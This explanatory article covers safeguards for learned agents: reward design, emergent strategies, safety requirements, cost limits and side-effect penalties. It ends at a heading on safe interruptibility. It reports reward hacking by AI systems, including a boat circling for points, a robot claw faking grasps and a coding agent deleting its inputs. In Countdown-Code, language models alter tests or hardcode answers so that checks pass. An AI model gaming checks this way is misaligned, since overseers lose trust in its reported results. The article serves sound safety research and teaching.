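# Safeguards for learned agents and why they must be tested again before each deployment

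## Learned agents and the strategies nobody programmed

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training rather than by rules somebody wrote by hand. Examples include game-playing programs, some robot controllers and the language-model systems that now write software or shop online. Their makers decide what to reward and which tools to provide, but the behaviour comes from training, so the makers cannot list in advance everything an agent will do to reach its goal. They therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep the agent's behaviour within stated limits. Engineers can train a safeguard into the agent, for example by penalising it for leaving a permitted area, or build one around it, such as a program that blocks payments above a certain sum. Only testing can show whether a safeguard works, and a test result applies to the particular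 agent and surroundings tested.

### Learning by trial and error

The usual way to produce such an agent is reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes this as learning which actions to take in which situations to collect the most reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as camera pixels or the position on a board, and takes an action. Its surroundings change in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy, and is now usually a large neural network. The agent tries actions without being shown the correct one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour,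 gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

Since an action may pay off only much later, training aims at a total over time. In symbols, it looks for the policy with the highest value of

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything left to chance, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the total. Two policies with the same total rank equally, however differently they earn it. This matters for safety because anything the designers care about but leave out of both the reward and the surroundings has no influence on what the agent learns.

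An agent's "goal" is shorthand for what its training rewarded. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that training a system with reward does not establish that it maximises reward once it is in use, and that a learned policy may differ substantially from the ideal one.

A language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, fits the same description once it has tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of applying reinforcement learning to such models. In the older way, an episode lasts one step, in which the model responds to a prompt and the response gets a score. In the newer way, the model is a policy that acts over many steps. It sees only part of the state of its surroundings, and it can call outside tools as well as write text. It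 receives reward when it completes the task (when its code passes a set of automatic checks, for instance) or in smaller amounts for progress along the way.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses WebShop, a simulated online store, as its example. The agent observes the current web page and the instruction, then issues a short text command, such as a search or a click on "buy now". The store returns the next page, a reward, and a signal for whether the episode is over. Go has a finite list of legal moves at every turn, but an agent with a browser and a code runner can issue almost any text, so listing all its possible strategies is even less feasible than in Go.

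### Emergent strategies and reward hacking

An emergent strategy is a way of reaching the goal that training or search produced and no designer specified. Sienicki and Sienicki don't use "emergent" to imply a sudden leap in ability, and they insist that an unexpected strategy can be acceptable. Some are better than anything people had come up with. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol and made a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Onlookers wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. A year later, the poker program Libratus beat leading professionals with enormous bets, sometimes around 10,000 dollars into a pot of one or two hundred. Strong players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad play, but many now use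 them.

A safeguard that stopped every unfamiliar action would have stopped these strategies too. But a winning strategy can carry a risk that its score does not show. Diplodocus, a program from Meta for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk, tended to play Germany as a naval power. This left Germany's western border open, so the plan depended on France not attacking. Most French players did not attack, and the plan worked very well. Dharna and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern, in which training for the highest average reward favours strategies that use up the safety margin human experts keep. Such a strategy can be legitimate and still collapse after a single hostile move.

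Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. Sometimes the measure is at fault. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed that it would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never needed to finish the course, and its average score was 20 percent above that of human players. In other cases the measure is reasonable, but the environment has a flaw that the agent can exploit. Agents training for small battles in the game StarCraft II ran out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently, which raised the agents' reward.

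A human judge does not automatically close such gaps. In one experiment, people compared video clips of a robot claw and chose the better attempt at grasping an object. The claw learned to stop in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a successful grasp on video. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. Coding agents try similar shortcuts today. One in *Tmax* (2026) deleted the documents it had to process, then wrote the invoice table by hand, and scored zero.

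The same training process produces the brilliant Go move and the boat going in circles. The reward goes up in both cases, so somebody has to compare the behaviour itself with what the designers intended.

### Hide-and-seek at OpenAI

The examples so far each involved a single surprise. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a series of surprises and reports roughly how much training separated them. Researchers at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with its own physics. In an "autocurriculum", learners create lessons for one another, because each time one team improves, the other faces a new problem.

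The arena had fixed walls and rooms, along with movable boxes and ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents had no information about objects outside their line of sight. At every scored step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite, and neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

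The designers did impose some rules. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 steps, or 40 percent, the seekers could not move and no agent earned any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Any agent that left an 18-metre square received a penalty of 10. According to Dharna and colleagues, the earliest versions of the arena had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it forever. The designers responded by putting walls around the play area and adding the penalty, apparently as a backup.

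Within those limits the teams began with crude running and chasing. After about 25 million games the hiders started to build shelters, pushing boxes together or against the walls and locking them. That worked for a long time. It took the seekers another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp to the shelter and go over the top. The hiders' answer came much faster, within about 10 million games: they used the preparation time to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. (These intervals add up to some 110 million games, while the paper gives 132.3 million for its default model to reach the same point, so the counts are approximate.)

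At around 380 million games, or some 91 billion steps of play, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the arena to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had thought that locking the ramps would be the last strategy, because it had apparently taken away the seekers' only useful tool. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built anything, which was the sixth and last strategy in the series.

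Agents could ride boxes because of how the designers had modelled movement. An agent moved by applying a force to its own body, and it could do this whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore push itself along and take the box with it. OpenAI wrote that the agents developed six strategies, "some of which we did not know our environment supported."

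Hiders also learned that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the outer wall, where seekers could not use it. The designers had built the walls to contain the agents and had not considered that ramps might get out. In a variant described in the paper's appendix, the hiders faced a penalty for crossing a boundary. They did not cross it, but they used a box to push the seekers, which the penalty did not cover.

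Baker and colleagues were studying how skills develop and did not test a safeguard. But suppose someone had tested, at 50 million games, whether a locked shelter would keep every seeker out. The seekers knew only how to chase at that point, so the shelter would have passed every trial. By 100 million games it would have failed, because the seekers had learned to use ramps. At 150 million, with the ramps locked away, it would have passed again, and the designers expected no further strategies. By 380 million it would have failed a second time. The game, its physics and its reward stayed the same throughout, and only the policies changed. A test early in training covers only the strategies agents have learned by then, so running ten times as many trials at 50 million games would have measured the shelter's performance against chasing more precisely without showing whether it could withstand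 ramps.

Hide-and-seek may not be typical of other settings, because it pits two learning teams against each other and each keeps changing the other's problem. An agent that trains alone on a fixed task has no such opponent and might run out of new strategies sooner. The boat in the lagoon shows that unforeseen strategies can appear without a learning rival, but it is little evidence of how often they appear late in training. The amount and kind of training also matter. OpenAI found that runs with smaller batches (a batch is the experience the algorithm processes in one update) never reached the ramp-locking stage in the number of games allowed. A tester who had seen only those runs could have thought they had seen every strategy.

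### Ability, tendency and whether the safeguard holds

The shelter at 50 million games held because the seekers had not yet learned how to get over it. A tester could easily have concluded that the shelter itself was secure. Avoiding this mistake means asking separately what an agent can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguard would stop it.

Ability, or capability, is the most familiar of these. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The word "tried" matters because a system can have an ability without showing it on a given occasion. Ability also depends on the setting. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents handled objects precisely when they built shelters, but they could not use that skill in other tasks, even with a small amount of further training.

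A system's propensity is what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats capabilities and propensities as separate targets of safety assessment. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) supports this distinction with experiments in which systems with similar abilities differed predictably in performance. The differences were caused by tendencies that a test of ability alone would have missed, such as risk aversion or a habit of giving opinions on matters beyond the system's knowledge.

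*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing both a system's abilities and its tendencies, and warns that people often discover unexpected ones only after release. It gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when the request was in an unusual encoding, which people discovered only after the system was in public use. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish abilities from tendencies, and add that a safeguard may never have been tested under the conditions in which it has to work.

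Suppose a shopping agent has a company card, and a program refuses any payment above 500 dollars. In a thousand trial purchases, no payment exceeds the limit. The record of completed payments would look the same if the agent could not operate the checkout page for expensive goods, if it could but habitually bought the cheapest item, or if it attempted forty payments above the limit and the program refused them all. Only the refusals are evidence that the limit works, so the tester needs a log of attempted payments as well as completed ones. If the agent could not operate the checkout page, the limit will not be tested until a later version can.

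## Stating what the safeguard must guarantee

The shopping agent's 500-dollar limit was easy to check because it was a specific number. Most goals for an agent's behaviour start out much vaguer, such as "it should respect people's privacy", and can't be tested in that form. Someone first has to write down who or what the safeguard protects, which behaviour would cause the harm, what the guarantee assumes, and how often a failure is tolerable.

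### From a wish to a rule a program can check

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through the conversion with a calendar agent that resolves clashes and can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email telling colleagues about the change. This disclosure happens even though nobody attacked the system and every tool worked as intended.

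Their method adapts a hazard analysis that engineers use in aviation. The analyst lists everyone who has a stake in the agent, including colleagues who never use it, and what each of them values. The analyst then restates each value as a loss to avoid, such as a leak of the user's private information or a late notice to a colleague. The next steps are to identify behaviour that could cause each loss and decide which losses are worth preventing. For the calendar agent, this produces two requirements in ordinary English. Notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees about a change.

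A language model can interpret those sentences, but a program cannot verify them, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite them again. All details of an event count as private from anyone not attending it, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Instead of "promptly", the new version requires that one email to every attendee directly follow each change. The new privacy rule is stricter than intended because it also blocks harmless details until the user releases them.

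A computer can check a guarantee that is stated formally. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the agent and its tools, and had a program search every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added, and ordinary rescheduling was still possible. The result depends on correct labels, because the agent can leak an event mislabeled "public" without breaking the rules.

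### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also begins with stating the requirement. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, recommends five steps to developers.

1. State the requirement. Developers can start from rules they already have. A usage policy that forbids customers to carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The institute also advises naming the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and any assumptions.
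2. Describe the planned safeguards. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards keep such people away from it altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example by having people attack the safeguards, and use outsiders to collect the evidence or to judge it.
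4. Plan regular reassessment, because safeguards that were strong enough at release can fail when new attacks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template that lists concrete questions to help developers apply its recommendations.

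*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the steps for a hypothetical developer. The developer must show that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant with safeguards stays below a threshold, which could be a number of deaths per year or a sum of money. The safeguards are meant to stop novices who have little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The safety case assumes, among other things, that the paid attackers in the test are on average more competent than real novices, and that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that a developer who has set thresholds on measured effectiveness can openly base the release decision on them.

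The institute wrote its principles for misuse, where the safeguard is meant to stop a person who wants something harmful. When the concern is the agent's own behaviour, there may be no such person, as with the calendar agent. The five steps still apply almost unchanged, and so do system and maintenance safeguards. Access safeguards have no exact counterpart because the agent is already inside the system. The nearest equivalent is to withhold tools and passwords it does not need. The requirement must specify the agent, including its version, tools and instructions, instead of a threat actor.

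The hypothetical developer's calculation assumes that novices give up when evading the safeguards takes too much of their time. This assumption applies poorly to learned agents because training does not naturally stop at that point, as the seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment showed.

### Three forms of limit, and an invented invoice agent

The invoice agent, an invented example, is a language-model agent in a company's accounts department. It reads incoming invoices and pays them through the company's bank, making about 40 payments each working day. It may pay only suppliers on an approved list, and a person must approve any payment above 10,000 euros before the money goes out. A forbidden payment is one that breaks either rule, and C is the total value, in euros, of forbidden payments on one working day.

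The company still has to decide how strict the limit on C should be. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing such a limit, but in practice the choice is mostly between requiring it to hold always, on average, or with probability at least p.

"Never" means that the agent makes no forbidden payment on any day. With P for probability:

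P(C = 0) = 1

A looser guarantee allows a fixed amount of damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) requires that damage in a single run never exceed Δ units, and shows that the agent must then keep count of the damage so far. In the paper's example, an agent can go left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage each time, or go right and finish. The best permitted policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy based only on the agent's current position must treat every visit the same way, so its only safe choice is to go right at once.

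"On average" means that the expected value of forbidden payments stays below a limit d, say 100 euros a day:

E[C] ≤ d

Most training methods for cost limits use this form.

"With probability at least p" means that a given day is free of forbidden payments with at least that probability, say 0.999:

P(C = 0) ≥ p

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) sets the same requirement for robots, which must stay within a safe set of states for an entire run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. The requirement must also specify whether the probability applies to each day or each payment. If the probability of staying safe is 0.999 per day and days are independent, the company has about a 22 percent chance of at least one bad day in a year of 250 working days. If it is 0.999 per payment, the company should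 expect a forbidden payment about every 25 days.

The same agent can meet one form of the guarantee and fail another. Suppose each line below gives an agent's true long-run record, scaled to 1,000 working days, or about four years.

| Forbidden payments in 1,000 days | Average per day | Never | Average at most €100 | At least 99.9% clean days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of €90,000 | €90 | fails | passes | passes |
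| One of €90 every day | €90 | fails | passes | fails |
| One of €200,000 | €200 | fails | fails | passes |
| None, because the agent pays nobody | €0 | passes | passes | passes |

A loss of 90,000 euros every four years satisfies the average limit because it is averaged with 999 clean days. It also satisfies the probability limit, which depends only on the number of bad days and not on how bad they are.

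In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found this kind of dilution in trained agents. They ran standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. On one task, the CPO algorithm averaged 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Tetteh and Fleming therefore also apply the limit to the average of the worst tenth. That would catch the single 90,000-euro payment, because the worst 100 of the 1,000 days average 900 euros.

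A limit on an average can still guarantee a probability if the company counts forbidden payments instead of euros. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of at least one unsafe event is never larger than the expected number of such events. An average of at most 0.001 forbidden payments a day therefore ensures that at least 99.9 percent of days have none. Keeping 99.9 percent of days free of forbidden payments does not ensure that average, however, because a single bad day could contain 40 of them.

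"Never" is a realistic requirement when something outside the policy, such as a program that compares account numbers with the approved list, can check every payment. Deciding whether an invoice is genuine often takes judgement, so the company will probably have to accept a failure rate for that and state it.

### The agent must still do its job

The agent that pays nobody has a perfect record in the table. A safety requirement on its own rewards this, so the invoice agent needs a second one. Let B be the share of valid invoices that the agent handles correctly by their due date:

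E[B] ≥ 0.95

For an invoice above 10,000 euros, asking for approval in good time counts as correct handling, since the agent cannot make a person answer.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the violation rate by itself can make a safeguard look better than it is. In simulated office tasks, an agent could check a prerequisite and then proceed, proceed directly, or do nothing. In teams of four, the agent that took the final action broke policy in 21.4 percent of risky cases when it received its teammates' message, and in only 1.0 percent when Zhu hid the message. But with the message hidden, the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. In other tasks, the message held information the agent needed to proceed safely, and hiding it lowered the rate of safe completion by 74 percentage points.

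Giving up performance does not always make agents safe, either. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on agents navigating among dense hazards, the agents' reward fell towards zero, but their worst episodes still far exceeded the safety limit.

*SkillHarness*, a framework for agents that operate computers, combines the two requirements in one figure. *SkillHarness* (2026) defines "completion under policy" as

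(1/N) Σ CᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of tasks, Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ is 1 if it keeps to the policy. An idle agent scores zero. But a score of 95 percent could mean that the agent left one invoice in twenty unpaid or that it paid one in twenty to a stranger, so the company needs the separate figures too. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, keeps unsafe completions apart from needless refusals. It also has a category for runs that a technical fault left unresolved. A day on which the bank's system was down should not go into the invoice agent's record as a clean day.

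### Forgotten cases and vague terms

Suppose a rule allows an agent to pay only approved suppliers, and an approved supplier's invoice arrives with a new account number that belongs to a fraudster. If the agent pays it, the agent follows the rule as written but does what the rule was meant to prevent. *PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes the policy an organisation has written from the policy it requires, and treats this mismatch as a separate kind of failure. Enforcing the written rule more strictly does not help. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which applies formal rules to agents' tool calls, likewise notes that a wrong rule or a missing exception in its own rules can still lead to a wrong decision every time.

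A test of *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, closely resembled the invoice agent's situation. According to *NOMOS* (2026), an attacker who knew the payment rules never succeeded by the test's own measure, but in 4.9 percent of the cases a payment was misdirected to an existing payee on the account. The system's developers wrote the attacker themselves, so the figure is little guide to how often this would happen in practice, but it shows that a payment can be wrong even when the payee is familiar.

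Vague terms cause a different problem, because two testers can disagree about whether the same payment broke the rule. *interwhen* (2026), which builds programs to check a model's work against written policies, gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check. "Ask a person about suspicious invoices" has the same problem. The company could replace "suspicious" with signs that a program can recognise, such as a changed account number or an amount more than twice the supplier's previous highest. Tests that use clearly worded policies may hide how common vague terms are. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark that uses a real retailer's policy documents, found that earlier benchmarks relied on short, simplified, unambiguous rules, whereas real clauses can have several valid readings.

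Translating the text into a program can introduce further mistakes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks that the program covers every relevant written requirement and that each rule faithfully expresses the requirement it came from. For the second check, a translator turns each formal rule back into English without seeing the original, so it can't easily read the intended meaning into a faulty rule. Neither check can find a case that the written policy left out.

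A better definition for the invoice agent makes a payment forbidden unless it matches one unpaid invoice from an approved supplier in both amount and account number. If the invoice total exceeds 10,000 euros, the payment is also forbidden unless a person has approved the invoice. The formulas for C do not change. Tying approval to the invoice total also stops the agent from paying an 18,000-euro invoice in two halves. It does not stop a supplier from splitting one order into two invoices of 9,000 euros each, and the definition surely has other gaps.

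The new definition also assumes that the account numbers on the approved list are correct, that the agent cannot edit the list or the record of approvals, and that the invoices in the test resemble those the company receives. These assumptions belong in the requirement, and any of them can become false after release. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) measured how changing conditions affected simulated cars merging into traffic. When conditions changed often, cars without a safety constraint collided in 17.5 percent of cases. A constraint fixed in advance reduced that to 6.7 percent, and one that the system kept adjusting to forecast conditions reduced it to 0.2 percent.

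## Penalties and cost limits in the training objective

Once a company has stated which payments are forbidden, it can try to train the invoice agent not to make them. The simplest method is a penalty. If c counts forbidden payments and λ is the price of each one, the agent trains on

r − λc

instead of on the reward r alone. The agent never receives the rule itself. It only earns less when it breaks the rule, so what it learns depends on the size of λ.

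### Choosing the size of the penalty

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each invoice it handles. Some invoices look odd, and one odd invoice in 20 is fraudulent. The agent can pay an odd invoice at once. It can ask a person first, which earns only 0.8 points because of the delay but cuts the chance of a forbidden payment to one in 1,000. Or it can leave the invoice alone and earn nothing. With these invented numbers, the expected reward for one odd invoice is:

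| Penalty λ | Pay at once (1 − 0.05λ) | Ask first (0.8 − 0.001λ) | Leave it | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.798 | 0 | to pay at once |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0 | to ask first |
| 1,000 | −49 | −0.2 | 0 | to leave every odd invoice |

A 2-point penalty is smaller than the loss from delay, so the agent keeps paying fraudsters. When the penalty is 1,000 points, even the small risk that remains after asking outweighs the reward, so the agent stops acting.

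A wide range of penalties works here, from about 4 to 800, but the company could calculate that range only if it knew the fraud rate and how often its staff miss a fraud. If fraud fell to one odd invoice in 100, the lower end would rise to about 22, and an agent retrained with a penalty of 10 would go back to paying immediately.

### A limit instead of a price

The company probably has no view on what a forbidden payment should cost in points. It does have a view on how many it can tolerate. A constrained Markov decision process lets it state that number directly. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent's surroundings: the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost cₜ at each step and a limit d. The task is to find the policy that solves

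maximise E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ d

This is the "on average" form of requirement. The cost can have its own discount factor. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) note in *PROSH* that designers often discount future costs less than future rewards, because they care most about keeping to the limit. When the two discount factors differ, the best policy may need to remember what has happened so far.

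The standard way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which combines both parts in one expression. With R for the total reward and C for the total cost,

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the best policy π is the one that training with a plain penalty of λ would produce. The difference is that the algorithm now sets the penalty itself. It measures the average cost Ĉ of the current policy and updates the multiplier λ:

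λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

The penalty rises while the agent is over the cost limit and falls while it is under. The step size η determines how quickly λ changes.

This example uses the odd invoices again, with a limit of 0.01 forbidden payments per odd invoice and a step size of 100. It assumes that the agent fully learns the best policy for each λ before the next update.

1. At λ = 0 the agent pays at once, and its cost is 0.05. The new λ is 0 + 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4.
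2. At λ = 4 paying at once is still slightly better, at 0.800 against 0.796. The cost stays at 0.05, and λ rises to 8.
3. At λ = 8 asking first wins, at 0.792 against 0.600. The cost drops to 0.001, well under the limit, and λ falls to 8 + 100 × (0.001 − 0.01) = 7.1.

After four more updates, λ falls to 3.5, the agent goes back to paying at once, and the cycle repeats. Over many updates, it pays at once in about 18 percent of rounds, so the average cost is exactly 0.01. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, so the switches are less abrupt.

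The best single policy for this problem is also a mixture. It pays a random 18 percent of odd invoices without asking, because an agent that asked every time would leave part of its allowance unused and earn less. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a similar example with a limit of 0.5, in which the best policy chooses each of two actions half the time. Blocking the action that counts toward the limit would rule out that policy. But a company that regards the limit as an emergency margin may be surprised when an agent uses all of it for speed.

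### What meeting the limit guarantees

Even a perfect solution limits only the average cost, so the worst episodes can still go far over the limit, as they did in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks.

The mathematics also describes the end result of training but little of what happens along the way. In the example, the agent exceeded the limit fivefold in each of the first two rounds. If the company stopped training when λ had just fallen to 3.5 and the agent had adjusted, it would release an agent that paid every odd invoice immediately. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that Lagrangian methods give good trade-offs with enough training and tuning, but do not guarantee safety during training or for the finished policy.

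Finally, the algorithm measures Ĉ in the training environment. Suppose the company releases the mixed policy and fraud becomes four times as common, including the frauds that staff miss. The policy then makes four times the permitted number of forbidden payments, and λ no longer adjusts because training is over. Tomashevskiy points out that a constraint fixed at design time can also become needlessly strict when conditions change.

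### Countdown-Code: penalising a known loophole

To find out whether a penalty stops reward hacking, researchers need a task in which they can recognise every hack. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built one from an arithmetic game. A language model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The puzzle is in one file and the test that checks the answer is in another. The model returns both files, so it can alter the puzzle or the test instead of solving the puzzle. Its training reward depends only on whether the returned test passes. A second score, not used in training, checks the answer against the original puzzle. An attempt counts as a hack if it passes the returned test but fails this second check.

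Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, while the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then tried training models to imitate about 15,600 solutions before reinforcement learning. The solutions were written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. About 1.2 percent of them were hacks, which the researchers' filter missed because they passed the tests they had altered. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate rose to 96.3 percent, and it solved fewer real puzzles as the rate climbed. Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero after the same preparation.

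Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on the Qwen model, the most susceptible one.

| Remedy | Hacking | Real puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction to leave the test alone | below 20% | settled near 40% |
| Strict version of the same instruction | below 20% | fell to zero |
| Instruction to use the loophole in training, removed afterwards | almost none after removal | fell early, then partly recovered |
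| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for a hack | below 20%, least with large penalties | recovered and kept improving |
| Removing the hacks from the imitation data | near zero | about 78%, the highest |

Instructions suppressed hacking faster than penalties did, but they harmed the model's performance on the real task. Of the remedies applied during reinforcement learning, only the penalty let the model keep improving at the task.

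The penalties were mild. An honest solution scored 1 point, a hack scored 1 minus the penalty, and a failure scored 0, so even with the largest penalty a hack scored 0.25 points more than an honest failure. An honest attempt had a higher expected score than a hack only if the model's chance of solving the puzzle exceeded 1 minus the penalty. This threshold was 75 percent with the smallest penalty and 25 percent with the largest, which may be why the larger penalties worked better.

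The effect partly carried over to other programming tests. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the researchers showed the model some of the tests and hid the rest. Increasing the penalty reduced the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests from 38 to 15 percent. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, the share fell from 14 to 3 percent. The model cheated there by writing the expected answers directly into its code, so the penalty reduced a kind of cheating it had never been applied to. Still, the original Qwen model had cheated in only 3 percent of its passing HumanEval solutions, so the penalised model cheated about five times as often as it had before any of this training. Another language model identified the cheats, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

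The penalty also had an unusual advantage because every hack in Countdown-Code requires a file change that the task does not call for. A program can therefore catch every hack by comparing the files before and after.

### Penalties for side effects

A company can only penalise harms it has thought of. Two older proposals tried to get around this by penalising any large change to the agent's surroundings.

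Researchers tested both on small grid worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of these for common safety problems. Each has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where it can be moved back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short route earns 45 visible points and 35 hidden ones, and the longer route earns 43 of each. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, did not account for whether the box could be moved back.

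Language models without a penalty have the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four on text versions of the grids without stating the goal. In the box world, their average visible scores were 6 to 10 points above their hidden scores. Since a box in a corner lowers the hidden score by 10 points, the models probably left the box stuck in most runs.

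*Relative reachability.* Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract λ times a deviation from the reward. The deviation measures how much harder it has become to reach other states:

deviation = (1/N) Σ max( reach(b, s) − reach(x, s), 0 )

The sum runs over all N states s, x is the current state, and b is a baseline state for comparison. The function reach(x, s) gives a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the faster the agent can get from x to s. Pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, whereas pushing it sideways makes fewer states unreachable. The longer route therefore scores higher once λ times the difference in penalty exceeds the 2 points the agent loses by taking it.

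A simpler measure covers only how hard it is to return to the baseline. It fails in the box world because both pushes get the maximum deviation of 1. Even the sideways push does, since the agent can move the box back only by ending up on its other side. The two routes are therefore penalized equally, and no value of λ can help. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300, and the agent took the unsafe route even with the best of them.

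The choice of baseline can itself cause bad behaviour. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When the baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems. But doing nothing is a poor baseline for driving on a winding road, because the car would crash, and an agent compared with that outcome would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

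*Attainable utility preservation.* Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still achieve after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent trains on

r − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The goals can be random. In the box world five random goals were enough, apparently because a stuck box interferes with almost any goal.

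This penalty also has to be the right size. With a small λ, the side effects came back. Reaching the real goal ends the episode and reduces every Qᵢ to zero, so the fraction equals 1 and the agent earns 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

Relative reachability in its exact form compares all pairs of states, which is impractical outside grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal on SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. On one task, the method caused 39 percent of the side effects of ordinary training and earned 11 percent more reward. On another it still caused three quarters of the side effects, and on a third it caused 63 percent and earned less reward than ordinary training.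 Raising the maximum penalty weight λ well above its default made the agent stop moving.

### Safe interruptibility

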